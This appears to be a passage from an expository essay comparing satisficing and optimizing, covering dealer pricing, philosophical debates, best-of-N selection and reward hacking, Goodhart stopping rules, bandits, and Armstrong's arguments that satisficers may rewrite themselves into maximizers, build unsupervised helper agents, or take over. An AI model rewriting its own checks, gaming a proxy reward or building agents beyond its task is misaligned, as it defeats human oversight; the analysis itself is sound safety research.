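In his Nobel lecture, Simon added that aspirations tend to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He suggested that a chooser who adapts this way might, in the long run, make the same choices as an optimizer who counts search costs. If sellers reliably reached the best threshold from many different starting points, they would optimize by effect, although none of them had solved the equation for $r$. A car dealer might learn the best threshold from experience, but a person who sells one house in twenty years can hardly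 do so.

Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied how 628 used-car dealers set their prices and found that 97% used some form of satisficing. Most of them set the initial price in the middle of the range for comparable cars. If a car hadn't sold after about 24 days, they lowered its price by about 3%. Another 19%, mostly smaller dealerships, started with a low price and left it there. The dealers also shortened the waiting time by about 3% for each additional competitor in the area.

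The dealers' rule has a side effect that Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox". Suppose a dealer prices a car at $20,000 and lowers the price by 3% twice, to $18,818. If a nearly identical car then arrives and similar cars elsewhere still cost the same, he prices the second one at $20,000. The lot now has two similar cars priced more than $1,000 apart. This is hard to explain if the dealer works out the best price for each car from current demand, but we should expect it if each car follows its own schedule. The price gap is therefore evidence about how dealers decide, which we couldn't get from their profits alone.

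The effect of competitors is harder to interpret. An optimizer might well cut prices sooner in a crowded market, so the adjustment suggests that experience has tuned the rule. But the figures don't show whether 24 days and 3% are close to the most profitable values.

When the probabilities are known, as in the two markets in the table, no threshold can beat $r$, which fits the survey by Artinger and colleagues. For real houses and cars, someone has to estimate the distribution of offers, and a threshold calculated from a wrong estimate may do worse than one the seller adjusts as offers come in.

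Simon described this use of optimization as a way of satisficing. In his view, a decision-maker can find either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and neither approach is generally better. A seller who assumes evenly spread offers and calculates a price of $280,000 is taking the first approach. Her price is optimal in the model, but she has to hope it is good enough in the actual market.

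### When waiting costs almost nothing

The two kinds of seller differ most when waiting is cheap. If waiting cost only $20 per offer, the optimizer's threshold would rise to $298,000. She would look at 50 offers on average, and her selection strength would be 5.6 bits, compared with 2.3 bits at $280,000. If waiting were free, she would hold out for $300,000 and practically never sell. A satisficer who wants $280,000 would still stop after five offers on average.

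The price on an offer is a proxy for the money the seller will receive, and some buyers promise more than they can pay. Suppose that 2% of offers come from people who name $299,000 and have no money, while the rest are honest and evenly spread as before. About 9% of the offers a seller accepts are then worthless if her threshold is $280,000, and just over half are if it is $298,000. The satisficer would run the same risk if she had chosen $298,000, but only the optimizer's threshold rises to that level because waiting costs little.

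The optimizer also has more reason to gather resources. On average she keeps $260,000 when waiting costs $8,000 per offer and $280,000 when it costs $2,000, so she should be willing to pay almost $20,000 to lower that cost. A seller who just wants $280,000 has no such motive, unless she might otherwise run out of money before a good offer arrives. Neither seller is protected against damage that the price doesn't reflect. If they consider only the price, both will sell to a buyer who plans to cut down every tree in the garden.

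Philosophers ask whether it can be rational to accept a good-enough price when waiting has no drawback. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), which Schmidtz quotes at length, Michael Slote describes a seller who accepts a suitable offer at once. He could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk, so search costs can't explain his choice. He accepts because he is moderate in what he wants, not because he is anxious about the deal or finds bargaining unpleasant.

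Schmidtz replies that the example is appealing because a seller who rejects a good offer in a real housing market takes a risk. To remove the risk, he imagines that offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together and the seller prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose $200,000 over $210,000. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, uses a similar pair of offers but sees a difficulty for maximizers too. When offers come one at a time, it seems reasonable to accept $150,000 and just as reasonable to hold out for more, whereas a maximizer should normally find one of these better. Maximizers can answer that people's preferences don't set an exact rate for trading money against convenience, but then the satisficer has no exact reservation price to match.

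*We Are Optimizers* argues against Slote using the example of a seller called Moe, who has five offers, each 20% higher than the last. He can take any of them at any time, and he cares only about the price. If Moe picks the fourth, he presumably rejects the third because it is lower, but by the same reasoning he should reject the fourth in favour of the fifth. If he says he picked the fourth because the buyer is a friend, then he also values friendship, and the fourth offer may be the best one for him.

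*We Are Optimizers* treats other examples of satisficing in the same way. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes staying on the Italian Riviera although she would be happier in Rome. The paper supposes that she has seven days left, that a day is worth 10 units on the Riviera and 12 in Rome, and that the journey takes a day and subtracts 2 units for hassle. Both plans then come to 70 units, so she loses nothing by staying. But the numbers were chosen to fit her decision, and with slightly less hassle Rome would be the better plan. As with the indicator function for the shopper, the example shows that an optimizer could have made this choice, not that Greenspan made it by optimizing.

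Tucker thinks neither side has made its case. Slote's example doesn't establish that true satisficing is rational, because Slote gives the seller a consideration that weighs against the extra money, which is that he doesn't need it. On Tucker's definitions, that comes closer to aiming for the best and settling for less than to wanting only enough. The critics rely on the premises that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it, and that we may disregard such a reason only if something else weighs against it. Tucker accepts the first premise but finds no good argument for the second. He suggests that some reasons make a choice reasonable without making it unreasonable to choose otherwise.

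Tucker proposes that a satisficer must prefer a better option only if the lesser one isn't good enough. This would answer the argument about Moe. If his third offer isn't good enough and his fourth is, he has to prefer the fourth to the third, but he may choose either the fourth or the fifth. Critics will ask why the reason to prefer a better offer should lose its force once the lesser one is good enough, and Tucker admits that he has no positive argument that it does. But the dispute is only about whether such a seller is rational. Even if the critics are right, someone can still decide to take the first offer above $280,000 and stick to that decision when waiting is free.

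## A maximizing search stopped by a threshold or a budget

Unlike a house seller, who has to wait for offers, a planning program can generate its own options, often thousands a second. The 2015 commenter had such programs in mind, with a threshold or a budget to stop them early. Whether stopping early makes a program safer depends largely on how it generates its options, but the commenter's list mostly covers when to stop.

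### Three procedures

Suppose a program has to find a plan, and a score measures how good each plan is. The program might search in any of these ways:

1. Hill-climbing until a threshold: it starts with some plan, scores every plan that differs from it by one small change, and moves to the best of these. It repeats this until the current plan reaches the threshold.
2. Drawing until a threshold: it picks a plan at random and returns it if it reaches the threshold. Otherwise it discards the plan and picks again.
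3. Best-of-N: it picks N plans at random, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score.

A hill-climber uses scores to decide where to look next, so it is an optimizer by mechanism in the strict sense. A program that draws plans until one passes uses scores only to decide when to stop, like the kettle shopper with a shuffled list. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring plan in its sample, so it is a maximizer over a limited set of options, though it doesn't use scores to decide where to look either. All three are searches with a stopping condition, but they carry very different risks.

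### One harmful plan in 10,000

Suppose there are 10,000 plans. One is harmful but has the highest score because the scoring is flawed. The threshold is met by 1,000 plans, including the harmful one. Each draw is equally likely to produce any of the 10,000 plans, regardless of earlier draws.

A search that draws plans until one passes is equally likely to return any of the 1,000 passing plans, so it returns the harmful one 0.1% of the time. This probability stays the same however long the search runs, even if the first 200 draws all fail.

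Best-of-N picks the harmful plan whenever it is among the N draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9999^N$. That is about 1% for $N = 100$ and 63% for $N = 10{,}000$.

A stricter threshold also raises the risk, so thresholds are not always safe either. If only one plan in 1,000 passes, a search that draws until it finds a passing plan needs 1,000 draws on average and picks the harmful plan 10% of the time. The table compares the two procedures when they need the same number of draws on average.

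| Average number of draws | Risk when drawing until a pass | Risk with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

For the same effort, the procedures carry about equal risk until the threshold becomes so strict that only the harmful plan passes. A faster computer raises the risk if the designers use it to increase N, but with a fixed threshold it only finds an acceptable plan sooner. If a fraction $p$ of plans pass, drawing until one passes makes no plan more than $1/p$ times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. The same limit underlies the design known as a quantilizer.

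Two of the rules in the 2015 comment weaken this protection. One sets the threshold at a fraction of the maximum, such as 90%. If the harmless plans score up to 100 but the flawed score gives the harmful plan 1,000, only the harmful plan reaches the threshold of 900, and the program will reject harmless plans until it finds the harmful one. The other rule stops once the search has probably reached the threshold. Since 29 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one passing plan, a program could make 29 draws and keep the best. This is the same as best-of-29, which picks the harmful plan about 0.3% of the time.

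### When scores guide the search

The figure of 0.1% depends on the draws being random. Suppose the threshold is 80 and a hill-climber starts from a plan that scores 50. Its best neighbour scores 64, and the best neighbour of that plan scores 77. From there, the best neighbour is the harmful plan, which scores 100. The hill-climber moves to it and stops because it passes the threshold.

From this starting point, the hill-climber picks the harmful plan every time because its path never reaches the other 999 passing plans. It would have ended up with the same plan without the threshold, so the threshold gives no protection.

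The threshold would have helped if the path had included a harmless plan that scored 81. Small steps make this more likely, because a program that takes them tends to stop just above the threshold, whereas one that takes large steps can jump far past it. But to know the risk, a designer would have to know how many starting points lead to the harmful plan first, and we can't infer that from the share of plans that pass.

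So the commenter's inference that a satisficer may share an optimizer's drawbacks is strongest for hill-climbing. The methods differ in a similar way if the program's plans can include gathering resources or building another agent. If such plans score higher than others, the hill-climber moves towards them, and best-of-N finds them more often as N grows. Drawing plans until one passes returns them only as often as they occur among the passing plans, though that may already be too often.

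### Plans that score the same

A program can also do harm even when its score is not flawed for the highest-scoring plans. The thread under *Defining a limited satisficer* describes two paperclip plans that get the same score, though only one of them kills all humans. If 1,000 plans pass the threshold and 300 of them include a catastrophe, a program that draws plans at random until one passes will pick a catastrophic plan 30% of the time. Raising or lowering the threshold helps only if it lowers this share.

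The commenter also suspected that accepting a score close to the maximum leaves more room for unscored quantities to vary. Whether it does depends on how these quantities are related to the score. Suppose ten quantities share a limited supply, so that their squares can add up to at most 1, and the score is the combined size of two of them (the square root of the sum of their squares). A maximizer sets the other eight to zero. A satisficer that accepts 90% of the maximum may leave those eight with a combined size of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$.

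If the eight quantities are kinds of pollution, the satisficer is more dangerous than the maximizer, as the commenter suspected. If they are things people value, such as clean water or free time, the maximizer reduces them to zero, while the satisficer may leave some. If the ten quantities don't compete for anything, the other eight can take any value whether the program maximizes or satisfices.

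Armstrong agreed that the paperclip example was a problem and replied that he was trying to penalize such side effects directly. Another commenter objected that a satisficer would use everything it has against an opponent who makes its threshold hard to reach. In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose an opponent blocks 990 of the harmless plans that pass. Only ten passing plans are left, so the chance of picking the harmful one rises from 0.1% to 10%, although the program and its threshold haven't changed. Armstrong answered that he wanted the threshold to depend on how hard the goal is. If the program lowered its threshold until one plan in ten passed again, the risk would fall back to 0.1%.

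### Trying low-effort plans first

Vaniver's remedy was to consider plans in order of increasing effort and harm to others. If the order is strict, the choice no longer depends on chance, and the program picks the harmful plan only if it comes before the other 999 plans that pass.

Ordering options by effort alone would work well as long as harm takes effort, but sometimes a harmful option takes less effort than a harmless one. If a program has to cut a factory's costs, and switching off a filter takes less effort than redesigning a pipe, it will switch off the filter every time. This is presumably why Vaniver's order also takes account of harm to others. But then someone has to measure the harm, and that measurement is a second proxy.

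Vaniver conceded that following the order strictly amounts to minimizing effort and harm. Following it strictly therefore favours plans whose harm the second proxy underestimates. He settled for a looser order to keep the search simple, but it also makes such errors less dangerous.

Suppose the program sorts the plans into ten classes of 1,000 by estimated effort and harm, then draws at random from the lowest class until a plan passes. Suppose also that the harmful plan has mistakenly been given the lowest estimate of all. If the program tried plans in strict order of their estimates, it would pick the harmful plan every time. With random draws, if 100 plans in the lowest class pass, including the harmful one, the program picks the harmful plan 1% of the time.

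One commenter in the thread thought of a satisficer as an agent whose utility function has a negative term for disruption and effort. Such an agent doesn't need a threshold, since it stops when the penalty for more effort would exceed the gain. But it is still a maximizer, with a different utility function, and whether it avoids a particular harm depends on whether the negative term covers that harm.

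### Best-of-N and reward models

Best-of-N is a way to improve a language model's answers. The model generates N answers to a question, and a second program, the reward model, scores each one. Developers train the reward model on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes Best-of-N as perhaps the most widely used method of its kind.

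In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how N affects answer quality when the reward model is a proxy. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons made by the large model, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell.

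To measure the amount of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers depart from what the model normally produces. For best-of-N it is

$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score fits the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, so the best budget depends on how good the proxy is. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with N up to 60,000.

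They also point out that random error can't explain the decline if it behaves like ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then half of any lead in the proxy score reflects true quality, so an answer with a higher score is still better on average. Stopping early would save effort, but it would improve the answer only if the proxy failed in some other way, such as the flaw that gave the harmful plan the top score.

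Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N, which they call the hacking threshold. They compare the decline to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

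In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose the harmless plans are worth between 0 and 1, in line with their scores, and the harmful plan is worth −100. A single random draw then averages 0.49. Best-of-N does best at $N = 9$, where it averages 0.81, and falls to about zero by $N = 100$. Drawing until a plan reaches the top tenth yields 0.85 and takes ten draws on average, so the threshold does slightly better here than the best budget.

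However, nobody could find this turning point from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the top plan were harmless. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best N, but it needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known. In our example, the sample would have to include the one harmful plan in 10,000.

The best budget also depends on how we measure success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats one drawn at random from the model. Earlier work had found best-of-N suboptimal for the average true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for the win rate if N is well chosen and the reward model usually ranks two typical answers correctly. They confirm that a large N still leads best-of-N to select bad answers, and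 they propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

A win rate measures how often an answer loses but not how badly. In our example, the win rate is highest at an N of about 100, where the selected plan beats a random one 98% of the time, but its average value is about zero, which is worse than the average for a random draw. A developer who tuned N by the win rate would therefore stop much too late if one of the rare losses could be a disaster.

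Better reward models allow more selection, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the average improvement over an unselected answer:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once the selection budget $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend that $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$. Since $K$ is roughly the logarithm of $N$, $N$ can then grow about in proportion to the data.

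They tested how the gain depends on $M$ with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. For each amount of data, they took the N with the highest average gold score. With the smallest proxy model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A fit to $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution, which makes a plan worth −100 practically impossible.

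*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified goal will tend to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. According to the paper, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes. Best-of-N shows the same pattern in our example, where one draw is safe but mediocre, nine draws are better, and thousands are disastrous.

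### Drawing until a test passes

Programmers also let language models generate answers until one passes a test. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with an imperfect checker that accepts a correct answer with probability $c$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $s$. If the model answers correctly with probability $r$, the first accepted answer is correct with probability

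$$\frac{cr}{cr + (1-s)(1-r)}.$$

As with the harmful plan, the number of draws doesn't appear in this formula, but the result depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where half the model's answers are correct, 95% of accepted answers are correct. On a hard task, where only 1% of the model's answers are correct, the figure is 17%.

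A larger budget can make accepted answers less reliable when a program faces a mixture of tasks. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, 87% of accepted answers are correct when the program gets one draw per task, but only 56% are correct when it keeps drawing on each task until an answer passes. The extra draws mostly go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is usually wrong. If we don't know in advance how hard a task is, a long search is therefore a reason to doubt the accepted answer. In practice, unit tests for code can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes.

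Some methods combine a threshold with a maximizing search. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a form of "satisficing alignment" that maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. On one safety dataset, its answers beat those of the best earlier method by 22.3% on a measure of helpfulness judged by GPT-4. Simon's job-seeker, by contrast, sets a minimum for every attribute and maximizes none. Because SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, it can find extreme solutions when the helpfulness score is faulty, and the threshold excludes only harms that lower the harmlessness score.

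### Stopping when improvement slows

One rule in the 2015 comment stops the search once the rate of improvement falls too low. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a version of this rule comes with a guarantee in reinforcement learning, where a program gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, much as a hill-climber moves towards higher scores. In 19.3% of the paper's experiments in small simulated worlds, training on a proxy reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

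Karwowski and colleagues represent a reward function as a direction in a space of possible behaviours. A point in this space records how often the program takes each action in each situation. The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is zero if they rank all behaviours in the same order. If it is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward. But the space has boundaries, because a program can't take an action fewer than zero times. When training reaches a boundary, it has to continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

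Suppose we know that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. If training moves in a direction within 60 degrees of the proxy, that direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward, so the true reward can't fall. At exactly 60 degrees, each unit of change in behaviour adds half as much proxy reward as it would in the proxy's own direction. So the program should stop when the proxy gain per unit of change falls below half its maximum. More generally, if the true reward lies within $\theta$ of the proxy, the program should stop when this gain falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum.

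The guarantee covers every true reward within the angle, but it assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a correct value for $\theta$. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. Calculating how much the behaviour has changed also takes a lot of computation in large environments. Measuring the improvement per training step would be easier, but a program that takes tiny steps would then seem to be improving slowly even if it was heading in the right direction.

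The rule prevented the decline in all of the experiments. But it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising, because it has to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

The angle is also easy to underestimate. In our example, the score and the true value agree on 9,999 plans out of 10,000, but the angle between them is about 75 degrees because the one exception is worth −100. Someone who judged the proxy by how often it is right would probably choose a much smaller angle and lose the guarantee.

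### Learning which option is good enough

So far, the program could score a plan at once, but often it has to try an option many times to learn how good it is. Researchers study this as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown average payoffs. Her "regret" is her expected total loss compared with always playing the best machine. If she knows nothing about the payoffs in advance, her regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays.

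A satisficer can do better under a different measure of regret. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) found that regret can stay finite when the player only needs a machine that is good enough. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, achieve finite regret for a wide range of problems with a method called SELECT. They count as regret only the amount by which a machine's average payoff falls short of the threshold. If at least one machine's average payoff exceeds the threshold, the expected total regret stays below a constant, however long the player continues.

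This result depends on measuring satisficing regret instead of ordinary regret. Suppose two machines pay 0.9 and 0.8 on average and the threshold is 0.7. A player who settles on the second machine has no satisficing regret, but over 10,000 plays she earns on average 1,000 less than she would have on the first.

SELECT also contains an optimizer. In each round, it runs an ordinary learning method designed to keep regret low relative to the best machine, then picks a candidate at random from the machines this method has played. It plays the candidate repeatedly and keeps it until a cautious estimate of its average payoff falls below the threshold, then starts a new round. If no machine is good enough, SELECT still has the optimizer's ordinary regret guarantee.

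Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, present a rule that doesn't call on a separate optimizer. If machine $i$ has paid $E_i$ on average over $n_i$ plays and the threshold is $R$, the player chooses the machine with the highest value of

$$n_i (E_i - R).$$

Suppose one machine has paid 0.4 on average over seven plays and another has paid 0.6 over two. With a threshold of 0.3, their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the player stays with the first machine, although the second has paid more on average. With a threshold of 0.7, the values are −2.1 and −0.2, so she tries the second machine, which she knows less about. The rule maximizes this value at every step, but that doesn't lead her towards the highest payoff. Once she has a satisfactory machine, the rule favours the one she has tested more.

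Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the player eventually settles on satisfactory machines if there are any. They also argue, with a proof that relies on some approximations, that even her ordinary regret stays finite if the threshold lies between the average payoffs of the best and second-best machines. But then only the best machine is good enough, so satisficing and optimizing lead to the same choice. She also needs to know something about the payoffs in advance to set such a threshold.

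They compare this rule with a simpler one, in which the player chooses machines at random as long as none has an average payoff above the threshold. When one does, the player chooses the machine with the highest average. The search for a satisfactory machine involves no optimizer by mechanism, and the player maximizes only after that search has succeeded.

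## A satisficer that can rewrite itself or build other agents

The programs discussed so far could choose only among plans for a task. A more capable machine might also be able to change its own code or write other programs. Becoming a maximizer is then another plan that may reach the threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that it may even be the easiest such plan.

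### Why becoming a maximizer is good enough

Armstrong's satisficer has a utility function $U$ and is content once its expected utility reaches a threshold. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the threshold is 9, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. The argument rests on an inequality:

$$E[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \ge E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}].$$

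The two agents have the same abilities and face the same decisions, but only the maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so the satisficer can't do better on average. Armstrong allows one exception, when other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. The inequality could also fail if the maximizer uses more resources to search and $U$ doesn't account for them.

Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself or turn itself into a maximizer, which would carry out the same strategy or a better one. Both plans reach the threshold, and for a program that can edit itself, the second may only require deleting the line that stops the search. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers manage to ban every variant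 of this move.

The inequality shows that conversion is acceptable, but not that the satisficer prefers it to other acceptable plans. The plan it picks again depends on the order in which it considers them. If conversion takes the least effort, Vaniver's ordering helps only if its harm estimate puts such plans far down the list.

Stopping the satisficer from changing its own code is not enough either, because it could build a separate maximizer. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that such a helper might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has met its goal. The satisficer might also build a paperclip machine that copies itself, which is far from a maximizer but could still do enormous damage. Armstrong agreed that a rule against creating a maximizer "or something similar" would be very tricky to write.

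### The game show

Some commenters doubted that a satisficer would ever need to become a maximizer. They argued that if it already expects to reach its threshold, it can stay as it is, and if it doesn't, it can make the same decisions as a maximizer without becoming one. The commenter BruceyB replied with an example in which a satisficer can't do this.

Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. So before the toss she can expect

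$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 9 = 8.5.$$

A maximizer would turn down the 9 and could expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10 = 9.$$

Staying a satisficer falls short of Sally's threshold and becoming a maximizer reaches it, so she rewrites herself.

Sally gets into difficulty because she applies her threshold to one decision at a time. Before the toss, she needs her later self to refuse the 9 paperclips, but when the time comes she will find them good enough. This gives her a reason to change her rule, but raising her threshold to 10 for the rest of the show would solve the problem and is a much smaller change than becoming a maximizer.

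Another commenter noted that Sally wouldn't have to rewrite anything if she followed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it. She would pick a strategy that refuses the first offer. Armstrong inferred that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the threshold, as in this example. With a threshold of 8.5, both strategies would be good enough and Sally could follow either.

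### Capping the utility

Armstrong's satisficer applies its limit to expected utility. Several commenters thought the limit should apply to utility itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing and the agent maximizes $E[\min(U, 9)]$.

The two designs treat a tiny chance of a vast payoff very differently. One commenter's example is a gamble that produces $10^{101}$ paperclips with probability $10^{-100}$ and none otherwise. Here it is beside two safer plans.

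| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected value with a cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10 paperclips | 9 | 8.1 |
| $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips | 10 | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ |

An uncapped maximizer takes the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. Armstrong's satisficer would accept any of the three plans. The capped agent makes nine paperclips, and it has good reason not to become an uncapped maximizer, which would gamble them away. It would also have no reason to become one on the game show, because it values 9 and 10 paperclips equally and expects 8.5 either way.

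But the capped agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Armstrong replied that one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the other is a maximizer from the start, so the only remaining disagreement was about terminology.

Armstrong's satisficer stops when it is 90% sure of ten paperclips, but an agent whose utility is capped at nine can still gain by becoming more certain. When it is 99% sure of nine paperclips, its expected utility is 8.91, and checking until it is 99.9% sure adds 0.081. If checking uses up nothing it values, it never has a reason to stop, and more resources allow more checks. When a commenter suggested rewarding an agent for making exactly nine paperclips, Armstrong answered that it would take over the universe to build better ways of counting them.

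We could combine the two designs by requiring a capped expected utility of at least 8.9. The agent would then reject the gamble and stop checking at 99%. However, the 2011 inequality holds for any utility function, including a capped one, so becoming a maximizer of the capped utility would also be acceptable. That maximizer would keep checking.

Another commenter hoped that a satisficer with several goals would be safer, since maximizing one goal could ruin its chances of achieving the others. Armstrong answered that two requirements, $E[U_1] > N_1$ and $E[U_2] > N_2$, reduce to a single one, $E[\min(U_1 - N_1, U_2 - N_2)] > 0$. The combined requirement is stricter. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets ten units of one good or ten of the other, and both thresholds are 4. The agent expects five units of each good, which meets both original requirements, but it always ends up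 4 short on one good and so fails the combined requirement. A correct version requires the smaller of the two expected surpluses to be positive. A maximizer of that smaller surplus would meet both original requirements whenever the satisficer could, so having several goals doesn't rule out conversion into a maximizer.

### Pressing a button

By March 2015 Armstrong had changed his view, writing that the real problem is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The definition does not require a satisficer to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal, although we imagine that it will.

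In his example, a satisficer can reach its threshold by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It has a minute before it needs to press, and any plan that ends with the button pressed is good enough. It could turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, which would certainly press the button. It could also become a maximizer of almost any other goal $v$, or of the opposite goal, $-v$. If pressing the button is bad for $v$, it is good for $-v$, so one of the two maximizers will generally press it. The satisficer could even send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, as long as it presses the button afterwards.

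Some commenters objected that utility should already include everything the agent cares about, so an agent that dislikes effort would press the button and stop. But such an agent is a maximizer with a penalty for effort. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, Vaniver's proposal sequence solves the problem, since a satisficer whose list begins with "press the button" will press it, but the whole difficulty is then in writing the list.

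### A satisficer designed by a maximizer

In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tried to specify the missing behaviour. He wanted a satisficer for a goal $u$ that would not help a maximizer of $u$ much or resist a minimizer of $u$ much. A satisficer that took over the world for the sake of $u$ would meet neither condition.

His proposal involves two maximizers with opposing interests:

- The designer wants as much $u$ and as little $v$ as possible. It doesn't know what $u$ and $v$ are, only that $u$ is easy to bring close to its maximum. Its only way to affect the world is to design the satisficer, which receives $u$ afterwards.
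- The verifier wants as much $v$ as possible and also cares very slightly about $u$. It sees the designer's reasoning and makes a single decision, whether to allow the satisficer to be built. In making it, the verifier reasons as if someone might release it into the world later.

The designer has no reason to propose a satisficer that increases $v$, and the verifier will block one that decreases it. Since $v$ could be almost anything, Armstrong hoped the satisficer would have to leave nearly everything except $u$ alone.

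The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubted that this would protect people. If none of the goals the designer considers for $v$ resembles human values, the satisficer could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any of those goals. Armstrong replied that it could hardly do this without getting people out of the way, which would affect $v$ after all, because almost any $v$ would be easier to maximize later with fewer people left to resist.

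Taylor then described a plan that avoids this effect. Suppose $v$ would otherwise end up at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The satisficer tosses a coin and hands control of the world either to a maximizer, which raises $v$ to 100, or to a minimizer, which lowers $v$ to 0. The expected value of $v$ is still 50. By choosing at random among many goals and adjusting the odds, the satisficer could keep the expected value of almost every goal unchanged. Even so, some agent with inhuman goals would almost certainly take over. Armstrong had mentioned that avoiding odd cases might require something other than a plain average over the possible goals, but he didn't work out an alternative.

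Even if the plan worked, it wouldn't show how to build a satisficer without an optimizer, because one maximizer designs the satisficer and another has to approve it. The satisficer's safety depends entirely on the conflict between them.

### Keeping expected utility inside an interval

A satisficer can become a maximizer because it has no upper limit on expected utility. In 2017 Armstrong added one. His "doubly bounded satisficer" acts so that its expected utility falls between a lower bound $q$ and an upper bound $r$. In general it won't turn into a maximizer of $U$, which might overshoot $r$, or into a minimizer, which might fall below $q$.

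If the agent knows the exact outcome of each plan, it can still become a maximizer of the interval's indicator function. Under uncertainty, it has other ways to satisfy its bounds.

Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it chooses. If it chooses at random, it gets 1/2 on average, and if it always takes the higher number, it gets 2/3. It can also take the higher number only when both exceed 1/2, and otherwise toss a coin. Both numbers exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the higher one then averages 5/6. Half the time exactly one does, and the coin toss yields 1/2 on average. In the remaining quarter, it yields 1/4. The overall average is

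$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{25}{48} \approx 0.52.$$

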